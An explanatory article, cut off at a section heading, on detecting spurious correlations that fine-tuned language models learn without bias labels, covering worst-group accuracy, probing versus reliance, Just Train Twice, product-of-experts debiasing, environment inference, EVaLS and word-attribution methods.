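# Finding the spurious correlations a fine-tuned language model has learned, without labels for the bias

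## What it means to find an unlabelled spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is an association that holds in a model's training data because of how people collected the data, but fails elsewhere. Language models readily learn such associations. In one common task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In MultiNLI, a large dataset for this task, the contradictions often contain a negation word. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to artefacts of the data collection. A model can therefore do quite well by looking for "never" and "not" while making little use of what the sentences mean.

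Models learn many of these associations during fine-tuning, when developers take a model already trained on a very large body of text (the base model) and train it further on a smaller dataset with a narrower purpose. The intended task is what the dataset should teach. An unintended factor, or confound, is a property that accompanies the intended task in the dataset but isn't part of it. It can be as simple as a word or as diffuse as a political slant. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a dataset of insecure computer code whose makers asked for vulnerabilities hidden the way a malicious programmer would hide them. Every example therefore combines a coding task with a malicious character. They occur together because the makers' specification caused both, so they need not occur together outside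 this dataset.

Statisticians use "spurious" more strictly, for any correlation that is not causal. By that standard, the correlation between the range of the tides and the brightness of the night is spurious because the moon drives both, even though the correlation is stable enough to predict one from the other. Bell and Wang (2024) give this example in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, and found a causal standard in only 12 of 287 machine-learning papers. Four other standards were far more common: whether the correlation would hold on new data (126 papers), whether it was relevant to the task (104), whether it would do harm (80), and whether a human would use it (53). Applying any of these four requires a view of what the developer wants from the model, which the data alone may not reveal.

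### An example with numbers

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples to mark emails as urgent or not urgent. The urgent emails among them happen to mention Monday often.

| | Mentions "Monday" | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 450 | 50 |
| Not urgent | 50 | 450 |

The rule "Monday means urgent" gets 900 of the 1,000 right, an accuracy of 90%. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a group as a pair of task label and spurious attribute, which gives four groups here, one for each cell of the table. The Monday rule scores 100% on the two large groups and 0% on the two small ones. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, so for this rule it is 0%.

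The 100 emails in the small groups are the counterexamples. They are the only emails on which the Monday rule and the intended rule give different answers, so they are the only evidence in the dataset against the Monday rule. Computing worst-group accuracy requires a bias label for each email, which records whether it mentions Monday. A text search could produce these labels, but only if someone already suspected that the word mattered. If the bias were a slant or a tone of voice, someone would have to read each example to label it.

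If we delete the 100 counterexamples, the Monday rule and the intended rule both classify all 900 remaining emails correctly. Training accuracy then can't distinguish the two rules. Neither can accuracy on new emails filtered in the same way, or worst-group accuracy over the two remaining groups, which is 100% for both. Ye and colleagues observe that ordinary training minimises average error without taking account of the attribute, so it tends to favour the attribute when that is easier to learn. Here the attribute is a single word, which is easier to learn than urgency. The insecure-code dataset is a real case with no counterexamples, since every example in it carries the malicious character.

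Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, tested a version of this deletion on real reviews. For a concept such as colour in shoe reviews, they found the label that was less common among reviews mentioning the concept and removed the reviews that had both. In the email example, this would remove the 50 non-urgent Monday emails and keep the other 50 counterexamples. They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on the full data and on the reduced data. For each label, they subtracted the model's accuracy on texts without the concept from its accuracy on texts with it, then compared the results across labels. With two labels, the Monday rule would score 200 points and the intended rule 0. After the deletion, the score for colour rose from 1.38 to 14.99, but the score for music in film reviews fell from 12.07 to 8.25,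 even though the deletion had strengthened the correlation in the data.

### Correlated, encoded, relied on

That last result shows why three easily conflated claims each need their own evidence: the factor is correlated with the label in the data, the model encodes the factor, and the model relies on the factor.

We can measure a correlation by counting examples, before any model exists. Half of all the emails are urgent, but 90% of those that mention "Monday" are. The odds of urgency are 9 to 1 with "Monday" and 1 to 9 without it, so the odds ratio is 81.

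A model encodes a factor if the factor can be predicted from the model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers compute between input and output. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the factor from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but because the probe is trained separately from the model, its success does not show whether the model uses that information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats this as a main limitation of probing. The probe may also be detecting something other than the property it is meant to detect. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe for grammatical category succeeds by detecting which word is present, because particular words go with particular categories.

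*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers *i*, *j* and *k* and computes three hidden values, *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output copies the second value and gives the other two zero weight. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first hidden value recovers *i* + *j* without error, but changing that value from 5 to a million would leave the output at 9. The output depends on *i* and *j* only through the second hidden value, so the network doesn't use the copy of *i* + *j* that the probe found.

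A model relies on a factor if its output changes when the factor changes and everything relevant to the task stays the same. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens résumés. An outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender but not whether the model's score depends on it, and a model may well encode gender without letting it affect the score. To test for reliance, researchers have to intervene and see how the output changes. They can edit the input, for instance by swapping the pronouns in a biography, or ablate the factor inside the model by removing the feature or direction that represents it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) ablated linguistic properties such as part of speech and found that high probe accuracy for a property did not mean that the model used it for its predictions.

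A feature's strong correlation with a label doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it either. In MultiNLI, having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second is associated with the label "contradiction", with an odds ratio of 10.01. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) edited this pattern out of sentence pairs and found that neither of the two classifiers they tested relied on it.

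Edits are also imperfect tests, because changing a word usually changes more than one thing about the text. Removing "Monday" from "the contract lapses Monday", for example, also makes the email less urgent. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) had a language model add and remove negations in product reviews, then filtered the results with two model judges. Model readers still rated 12 to 22% of the edits that passed as changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or as broken text.

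### What "without labels" lets in

A method that works "without labels" uses no bias labels on the training examples. In the stricter cases, nobody knows what the spurious factor is. Methods described this way can still use a good deal of other help.

Methods that work without bias labels usually still use task labels. For example, a method that looks for a classifier's mistakes needs the correct label for each input, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", to identify them.

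Allowing bias labels in the validation set is less obvious, but it matters more. Developers train a model under several settings and keep the version that does best on held-out examples. Choosing by worst-group accuracy requires bias labels for those examples, and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) stresses that every method in its comparison needed them, including the methods that use none in training. On a set of bird photographs in which the background correlates with the kind of bird, Liu and colleagues' method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% when they tuned it with bias labels and 62.5% when they tuned it for average accuracy. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that, without bias labels for validation, many methods for inferring groups did worse than plain training on photographs of celebrities.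 Liu and colleagues acknowledge that whoever labels even a small validation set must already know which correlation to worry about.

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) offers a method that can sometimes avoid this problem. It replaces the bias labels in the validation set with the predictions of a deliberately biased model. If that model has learned the Monday rule, it marks exactly the Monday emails as urgent, and crossing its predictions with the true labels rebuilds the four-cell table without anyone having to think of Mondays. If it has learned a mixture of the Monday rule and the intended one, the cells will be mixed too. If the validation emails contain no counterexamples, two of the cells are empty and the method can't work.

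Finding a spurious correlation also takes judgement, because a search for features that correlate with a dataset's labels will return features of the task itself along with the confounds. Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model make this judgement by asking it for patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that a person inspect the direction their method returns and decide whether it is worth removing. Zhou and colleagues went further and had ChatGPT write the concept labels. It agreed with the human labels 90.4% of the time on whether a restaurant review discusses service, close to the human annotators' average agreement of 92.9%. This saves a lot of labour, but the result is still a labelled dataset, and the experimenters chose the concepts.

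### Weight updates, directions and dictionaries

A language model stores what it has learned in large matrices of numbers called weights. Fine-tuning changes these weights, and the weight update, written Δ*W*, is the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's. Anyone who has both models can compute Δ*W*, so it is a natural place to look for what fine-tuning added, including anything unintended.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters by restricting the rank of the update. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, for example, has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA freezes it and learns two smaller matrices, such as one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, whose product is the update. Together they have 65,536 entries, 1/256 as many. The low rank also makes the update easier to study, because it depends on at most eight independent directions in the input activations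 and changes the output along at most eight.

The singular value decomposition finds those directions and sorts them by strength. It splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, as in this small case:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\4.5&4.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-1.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}
$$

The left-hand piece of the sum measures how far an input points along (1, 1), its reading direction, and produces an output along (1, 3), its writing direction. The right-hand piece has reading direction (1, −1) and writing direction (3, −1). The two reading directions are perpendicular, and so are the two writing directions. Each piece stretches an input along its reading direction by a factor called its singular value, which is about 6.7 for the left-hand piece and 2.2 for the right-hand piece.

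A singular value decomposition splits a weight update into pieces and ranks them by size. The piece with the largest singular value supplies a pair of directions, known as the top singular vectors. When this piece is much larger than the rest, it may represent one thing the model learned, but its size alone doesn't show what it represents. It could be the confound, the intended task or a blend of both, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues need several assumptions about the data to argue that it is the confound.

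An activation vector mixes many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to approximate each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a fixed direction multiplied by a number for how strongly it is present. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises the use of many features. People can recognise what a good share of the features respond to, such as female pronouns, which lets them describe in words part of what a vector represents. The dictionary does not grow during a search, however, so a factor without its own feature will be spread over several features or missing.

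### Scoring what a method finds

To test such methods, experimenters need cases where the factor is known, either because they planted it or because annotators recorded it. They run the method without that information, then compare its output with the known factor. The agreement between the two is called recovery, and how to measure it depends on whether the method returns a set of examples, a direction or a name.

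Suppose a method returns 150 of the 1,000 emails as suspected counterexamples, and 80 of them really are. Its precision is 80/150, or 53%. Its recall is 80%, because there are 100 counterexamples in all. Since counterexamples make up 10% of the data and 53% of the returned set, the set is enriched 5.3 times. Precision and recall can differ widely. In Liu and colleagues' bird photographs, the set of suspects contained 87.5% of the worst group, but only 19.1% of the set belonged to that group. The group made up just 1.2% of the training data, so the set was still enriched nearly 16 times. A person looking through such a set may not be able to tell what the factor is, even if the set is good enough to retrain a model with.

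The obvious way to score a direction is by the cosine of its angle to a reference direction, which is 1 if the two are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. If there is both a reading and a writing direction, researchers take both cosines and ignore their signs, because the signs of singular vectors are arbitrary. They commonly use bias labels to build the reference, subtracting the average activation of examples without the factor from the average of those with it. They can also measure how well the direction separates the two groups of examples. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a random example with the factor scores higher along the direction than a random example without it.

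Klein shows that a direction can sort examples perfectly by one property while also measuring another. Let *T* be the property a direction should measure and *N* another property that tends to accompany it, each either 0 or 1, and compare the scores *T* and *T* + 0.5*N*. The second score is at least 1 when *T* = 1 and at most 0.5 when *T* = 0, so both scores have an AUROC of 1, but only the second changes when *N* alone changes. Klein fitted many directions to tell surgeons from nurses in short biographies, using training data in which gender matched occupation 90% of the time. Among directions with equivalent AUROC in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, swapping the person's gender shifted the occupation score by between 9% and 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Conversely, a direction that sorts biographies by gender may partly measure occupation. These edits test what the score tracks in the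 text, not whether the model relies on it.

A name for the correlation in words is the most useful result and the hardest to score, because someone must decide what counts as a match. Ravuru and Srivastava's method produced ten patterns on a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not and annotated for eight demographic identities. Six of the patterns contained identity words, and together they covered every identity except "male" and "female", a recall of 75%. Precision is harder to state because three of the remaining patterns, derogatory language, interjections and frequent use of "you", had no counterpart among the annotations. A strict count would treat them as false alarms, but the annotators had recorded only identities, and frequent "you" could be a real confound that nobody thought to label. Derogatory language is close to what "toxic" means, so that pattern may not be spurious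 at all.

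## Using the model's own mistakes to infer hidden groups

A classifier that relies on "Monday" to predict urgency misclassifies exactly those emails that break the correlation between the two. An early family of methods, most of them from 2020 and 2021, uses such mistakes to find counterexamples without anyone having to know what the correlation is. They train a first model that is likely to learn the spurious correlation, treat the examples it gets wrong as probable counterexamples, and train a second model with more weight on those examples.

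### Weak first models

The first model should learn the shortcut and little else. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tested whether brief training produces such a model. They planted a shortcut in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, by adding a digit to 30% of the examples. Each digit stood for one of the three labels and matched the correct label in 60 to 90% of cases, depending on the run. They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. Early in training, its accuracy reached 100% on test examples where the digit was always right and fell almost to zero where it was always wrong. A digit is a very easy shortcut to learn, though, so the result may not carry over to something diffuse like a political slant.

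For the naturally occurring biases in MNLI, they trained the first model on about 2,000 random examples for several passes, so that its predictions became confident. They then ran it on the rest of the data. In one version of the method, they weighted each example by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the first model gave to the correct label. An example with *p* = 0.95 then gets a weight of 0.05, and one with *p* = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.9.

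Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, made the first model weak by making it small. It had 4 million parameters and reached 67% accuracy on MNLI, against 84% for BERT. They trained BERT together with this frozen model in a product of experts, which adds the two models' scores for each label. In the case of two labels, let *w* be the small model's score in favour of the correct label and *m* the main model's. The loss on one example, and the strength with which that example pushes *m* upwards, are

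$$
\mathcal{L}=\log\left(1+e^{-(m+w)}\right),\qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m}=\frac{1}{1+e^{m+w}}
$$

Suppose the main model is undecided, so *m* = 0. If the small model is confidently right (*w* = 5), the push is 0.007. If it is confidently wrong (*w* = −5), the push is 0.993, about 150 times as strong. After training, only the main model is used to make predictions.

Sanh and colleagues also sorted 1,000 of the small model's most confident mistakes by hand. In 43% of them, the model had predicted "contradiction" for a pair with a negation in the second sentence. In another 43%, it had predicted "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) for a pair with at least five words in common. Researchers already knew about both patterns, so this is good evidence that the mistakes can reveal biases the model has learned, although five shared words may be common among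 sentence pairs generally. They also noticed a pattern they had not been looking for, in which words like "dull" and "boring" often went with a prediction of contradiction. So a person can sometimes name a bias by reading the mistakes, but the method doesn't supply the name.

Both groups tested their second models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs with heavy word overlap in which the second sentence follows from the first only half the time. The product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on the pairs where it does not follow, but lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 81.1% on the pairs where it does, and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MNLI. Utama and colleagues' three ways of using the first model's predictions raised overall accuracy on HANS by 6.2 to 7.1 points. The same techniques gained 6.4 to 7.7 points with a first model built by hand around a known bias, so knowing the bias in advance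 helped little here. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) extends this two-model approach to shallow patterns that only rule out some obviously wrong answers.

### Just Train Twice on the emails

Liu and colleagues reduced the recipe to its simplest form. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary model for a few passes through the data and collects every training example it misclassifies into an error set *E*. It then trains a second model with the loss

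$$
J=\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(x,y)
$$

where ℓ is the usual loss on one example and λ is the upweighting factor. In practice the second model simply sees each example in *E* λ times per pass. The first round has to stop early, because a model that trains for long enough can memorise the data and leave *E* empty. On both of their text datasets, Liu and colleagues settled on two passes and λ = 6.

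Suppose the first model learns the Monday rule perfectly from the 1,000 emails. It misclassifies the 50 urgent emails without "Monday" and the 50 non-urgent emails with it, so *E* contains exactly these 100 counterexamples. With λ = 6, they count as 600 emails against the other 900. The Monday rule's accuracy on the reweighted data falls from 90% to 60%, while the intended rule remains 100% accurate. With λ = 9, all four cells of the table have equal weight, and "Monday" no longer helps predict urgency. Above 9, the correlation reverses. At λ = 20, a model that calls an email urgent because it does *not* mention Monday would be right 69% of the time. The best λ depends on how rare the counterexamples are, which is unknown without bias labels.

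A more realistic first model also makes mistakes that have nothing to do with Mondays. Say it misclassifies 200 of the other 900 emails because they are ambiguous, oddly phrased or wrongly labelled. *E* still contains every counterexample, but they make up only a third of it. With λ = 6, the Monday rule now scores 76% on the reweighted data, so the upweighting does much less to discourage it. The second model also trains on each wrongly labelled email in *E* six times, which encourages it to learn the wrong label.

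If we delete the 100 counterexamples, *E* is empty and the second round is ordinary training again. A real first model would still get some emails wrong, but no weighting of the emails could favour the intended rule, because both rules fit every email that is left.

Sanh and colleagues saw their method approach this limit when they planted a prefix that indicated the label in 20,000 MNLI examples and varied how often it was correct. When the prefix was correct at least 60% of the time, the product of experts held up better than ordinary training. As that share approached 100%, few counterexamples remained to learn from, and the accuracy of the product of experts dropped too.

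### How well the mistakes match the hidden groups

Liu and colleagues could check what was in the error sets because their datasets came with bias labels. In MNLI, the labels record whether the second sentence contains a negation. In CivilComments, the toxic-comment dataset described earlier, they record which of the eight demographic identities a comment mentions. The worst groups under ordinary training were neutral pairs with a negation in MNLI and toxic comments that mention Christians in CivilComments.

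| | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Worst group's share of the training data | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Worst group's share of the error set (precision) | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| Share of the worst group caught (recall) | 67.1% | 96.9% |
| Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Worst-group accuracy, training with bias labels | 77.7% | 69.9% |

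Judging by the MNLI figures, the error set held about 30% of the training data, so a random set of the same size would have caught about 30% of the worst group. The error set caught 67%, but 98 of every 100 examples in it came from other groups. It did over-represent examples that go against the link between negation and contradiction. Neutral pairs with a negation were 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and contradictions without one were 1.35 times as common, while contradictions with a negation were only 0.19 times as common. Still, someone reading through the set would mostly see ordinary hard examples. Sanh and colleagues got a much cleaner sample from a small model trained on the same dataset by looking only at its most confident mistakes.

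The gain on CivilComments, from 57.4% to 69.3%, is real, but it is poor evidence that the method found the identity groups. The error set held about 11% of the data, and toxic comments appeared in it at around 8.5 times their normal rate, whichever identity they mentioned. Non-toxic comments that mention an identity, which are counterexamples to the association between identities and toxicity, appeared at only 0.03 to 0.09 times their normal rate. This is what we would expect if the first model had classified nearly every comment as non-toxic. The method would then be upweighting the rarer label, largely regardless of identity. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well on this dataset as training with bias labels.

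Label imbalance also affected the error set for the bird photographs. Waterbirds on water fit the correlation between bird and background, yet they were over-represented in the error set by a factor of 2.4, probably because waterbirds make up only 23% of the data. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each example in the original error set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points, so the number of examples from each group mattered much more than which examples they were.

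In more recent experiments, Ravuru and Srivastava left Just Train Twice out of their CivilComments comparison because BERT's error rate, about 3%, was too low for the upweighting to work. Liu and colleagues' error set was nearly four times that size. After tuning, they used a different optimiser for the first model than for the second. The contrast suggests that the method's success on CivilComments depended on a badly trained first model.

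Ravuru and Srivastava applied Just Train Twice to models trained on MNLI, then tested those models on SNLI, another dataset for the same task. The method lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 80.09% to 75.43%, and that of RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, from 84.26% to 81.85%. Some loss might result from giving up shortcuts that also work on SNLI. But a product of experts built on the patterns they had identified improved BERT's accuracy on HANS and left its SNLI accuracy at 80.24%, so giving up shortcuts need not lower accuracy that much.

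### From mistakes to groups

Just Train Twice divides the data by whether the first model was right. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, search for the division directly. They want two "environments" in which the first model's predictions relate to the labels as differently as possible. Let *q*ᵢ be the probability that example *i* belongs to a given environment, Φ(*x*ᵢ) the first model's score for it, and *s* a number that multiplies all the scores. The search keeps the first model fixed and chooses the *q*ᵢ to maximise

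$$
\left|\;\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell\big(s\,\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\right|\quad\text{at } s=1
$$

This measures how much the loss in an environment would change if the first model became slightly more confident. For a model that has learned the Monday rule, more confidence lowers the loss on the 900 emails that fit the rule and raises it on the 100 that don't. These effects cancel when an environment mixes the two kinds of email, so the search puts them in separate environments. A second training run then trains a model to work in both environments, for instance by minimising the loss in whichever has the higher loss.

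Because CivilComments is so large, Creager and colleagues replaced the search with a quicker approximation. It ended up dividing the comments into those the first model got wrong and those it got right, much as Just Train Twice does. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for training with bias labels. In a later comparison on MNLI, in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024), the method did worse than ordinary training, reaching 61.2% against 64.8%.

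One of Creager and colleagues' experiments shows that environment inference can fail when the first model learns the intended feature instead of the spurious one. The task was to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. Colour agreed with the label in 85% of the training images, and this correlation was reversed at test time. They also flipped 25% of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. Ordinary training picked up colour and scored 13.8% on the test, while environment inference scored 68.4%, not far below the 75% that a perfect shape classifier would get. When they flipped fewer than 10% of the labels, shape became the better predictor. The first model then learned shape, so ordinary training did well, but environment inference failed because it treated shape as the spurious feature. Replacing the first model with a hand-written colour detector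 fixed the problem at every noise level, but that requires knowing that colour is the confound.

The first model's mistakes are the examples that don't fit whatever rule it learned, and the user has to assume that this rule was a shortcut. If the first model had learned the intended rule for the urgency task, its errors would be ambiguous and mislabelled emails, and nothing in the procedure would indicate this.

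GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the first model's activations instead of its mistakes. As Ravuru and Srivastava describe it, the method compresses the activations, sorts them into clusters, and treats the clusters as groups for a second round of training. The clustering is done separately within each label, so the 50 urgent emails that don't mention Monday might form their own cluster, or they might be spread across clusters based on length or topic. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the clusters are numbered but have no descriptions.

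### Bias labels in the tuning

Creager et al. and Liu et al. both used bias labels on validation data to choose their settings. For Just Train Twice, these labels mattered even more on photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender, than on the bird photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 81.1% with tuning on bias labels but 40.6% with tuning for average accuracy, which is below the 47.2% from ordinary training. The email example shows why average accuracy is a poor guide. If the validation data has the same 90% correlation as the training data, average accuracy gives little reason to prefer a setting that stops the model from using the Monday rule.

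Very few labels may be enough. On the bird photographs, Just Train Twice did as well with 119 labelled validation examples (86.9%) as with the full set, but someone still had to know what to label.

Ghaznavi and colleagues tried to remove this last dependence with EVaLS, which retrains only the last layer of a trained model, using held-out data with ordinary task labels. EVaLS splits the held-out data in two. From one half, it takes the *k* examples of each label with the highest loss and the *k* with the lowest. The high-loss examples stand in for the minority groups and the low-loss ones for the majority, so the combined set should be roughly balanced. On the other half, it runs environment inference and crosses the two resulting environments with the task labels. It then picks the *k* that gives the highest accuracy in the worst of these cells.

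With no bias labels at any stage, EVaLS raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.4% on the bird photographs and from 47.4% to 85.3% on the celebrity photographs. It can also do better than methods that use bias labels. In one test, the experimenters labelled only one of two shortcuts in a set of composite images. Retraining on groups balanced for the labelled shortcut left the model vulnerable to the other, and EVaLS, which used no bias labels, did better on the two together.

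These successes are all on images. Ghaznavi and colleagues ruled MNLI and CivilComments out of scope because environment inference barely separated the groups there. They measured separation by how much the minority group's share differs between the two environments. The difference averaged 28.7 percentage points on the image datasets, but only 0.8 points for the minority class in CivilComments, and 1.1 and 1.9 points for two of the three labels in MNLI. They argue that the attributes in these text datasets are unevenly distributed but do not predict the label. That is hard to reconcile with MNLI, where negation clearly predicts contradiction. When they used bias labels to choose the settings, the same sampling method reached 75.1% on MNLI and 68.0% on CivilComments, so the step that fails on text seems to be tuning without bias labels. In a 2025 workshop paper on the same method, *Exploiting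 What Trained Models Learn for Making Them Robust to Spurious Correlations*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues again claim that it needs no bias labels for training or tuning.

The EVaLS paper does not claim that the method identifies the spurious attribute. EVaLS is designed to make a model robust to whatever shortcuts it has learned, so the user gets a repaired classifier but no explanation of which shortcuts the original relied on.

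### Looking for what the mistakes share

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) gets somewhat closer to such an account. It too starts from a trained classifier and a held-out set with task labels. For each label, it pools the examples that the model assigns to that label, whether correctly or wrongly. In the email example, the pool for "urgent" would hold both urgent and non-urgent Monday emails. The two kinds have different true labels but the same prediction, so any shared feature that leads to the prediction may be a shortcut.

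To extract it, Zheng and colleagues learn a small set of directions in the model's activation space. They project each example's activations onto these directions, and adjust the directions until the model's last layer makes the same prediction from the projection as from the full activations. A second term in the objective keeps the projection close to the original activations. They then retrain the last layer to classify the full activations correctly while doing badly on the projections alone. The method produces a corrected model and a set of directions, which an investigator could in principle examine and compare with a known factor.

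The method still depends on the model making the right kind of mistakes. A non-urgent email that says "deadline" may share real signs of urgency with the urgent ones, and the objective doesn't keep those signs out of the learned directions. In the filtered set of 900 emails, a model following the Monday rule would not wrongly mark any email as urgent. The pool would then contain only urgent emails that mention Monday, so the directions could represent Monday, urgency or both.

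## Naming surface patterns in the text

An error set shows which examples break the model's shortcut, but someone still has to work out what the shortcut is. When it depends on a word or a pattern of words, a method can try to return that pattern. A developer who sees "Monday" at the top of the resulting list can then decide whether the model should rely on it.

### Scoring each word's influence

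Attribution methods score every word in an input by how much it influenced the model's prediction. Many of them use gradients. A language model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector called an embedding. The gradient for a token gives the rate at which the output would change with each entry of its embedding. If *x*ᵢ is the embedding of token *i* and *f* is the model's output, two common scores are

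$$
\lVert\nabla_{x_i} f\rVert_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_{x_i} f\cdot x_i
$$

The first is the length of the gradient. The second, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient and the embedding entry by entry and sums the results. Integrated gradients is a variant of this that averages the gradient over many steps between a blank input and the real one. LIME, which uses no gradients, hides random subsets of the words, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the words that remain.

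These scores can differ completely between methods. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one method gives "eastwood" the highest score of any word and two others give it the lowest. Asking people which words matter wouldn't show which method is right, because the model may use different words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, points out that planting a shortcut provides a ground truth for what the model relies on, which human judgements can't.

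Bastings and colleagues enlarged two sets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments by 20% each, adding examples whose labels depended only on made-up tokens. In the simplest version, "#0" meant one label and "#1" the other. In a harder version, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label. In a third, the token determined the label only if another special token was also present. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the enlarged data. These models scored at least 99.7% on new texts labelled by the planted rule, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. On ordinary test data, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average, so a standard test would have given almost no sign of them.

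They then checked whether each method ranked the planted tokens highest. For the shorter film reviews, the table gives the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted.

| | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| LIME (3,000 samples) | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

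The length of the gradient worked almost perfectly for BERT, scoring at least 0.99 on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, but averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking its length gave scores of only 0.34 to 0.46. Entries of opposite sign cancel in an average, so a gradient of (3, −3) has a length of 4.2 but an average of 0. An earlier study had found single-token shortcuts only 12 to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to this kind of averaging.

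So attribution can find a planted word if the developer picks the right method for the model. But every text in this test contained the shortcut, and the scoring used the correct number of tokens. A person would also notice "#0" immediately, whereas "Monday" is an ordinary word that might be highlighted for good reasons. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) objects that tests with planted tokens cover only extreme cases. Bastings and colleagues limit their claims to shortcuts made of particular words. Highlighting can't easily show that two sentences have many words in common, which is the shortcut HANS tests for.

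### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder situation, although only on images. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class, and trained models on the results. They counted a model as spurious if adding the same tag, pattern or blur to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it assigned fewer than 10%.

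When the experimenters knew about the tag, attribution found it fairly well. On the hand X-rays, the highlights' similarity to an ideal map of the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But highlights from normal models, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that the model used it. Even when the experimenters knew about the blur, no method reliably revealed that a model relied on it.

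To imitate a developer who doesn't know about the tag, they compared the highlights of spurious and normal models on images without it, and concluded that the highlights gave no clear sign of the problem. But for three of the four attribution methods, the similarity on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the two models' highlights did differ, which makes the conclusion less certain. Still, two separately trained models might differ that much for other reasons, and a developer usually has only one model.

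In their more direct study, 200 users rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for the spurious model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so people became slightly more wary but did not reject the model. Among participants who had been warned about possible spurious signals, the median fell to 2 only for those using a concept-based method. That method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, so the user must already have the right concept in mind. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this pessimism, proposing a different measure and arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals.

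A newer test, *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), takes classifiers that use both an image and a text, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, and flags predictions where the split is unusual. On one dataset, a planted mark in the image raised the image's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%. Flagging unusual splits caught 81.0% of text shortcuts at one setting, with false-positive rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on the two datasets. Nobody has to name the shortcut first, but the method only works if relying on the shortcut is unusual for the model. If most urgent emails mention Monday, for example, the model normally relies on "Monday", so the method won't flag it.

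### Words whose neighbours change

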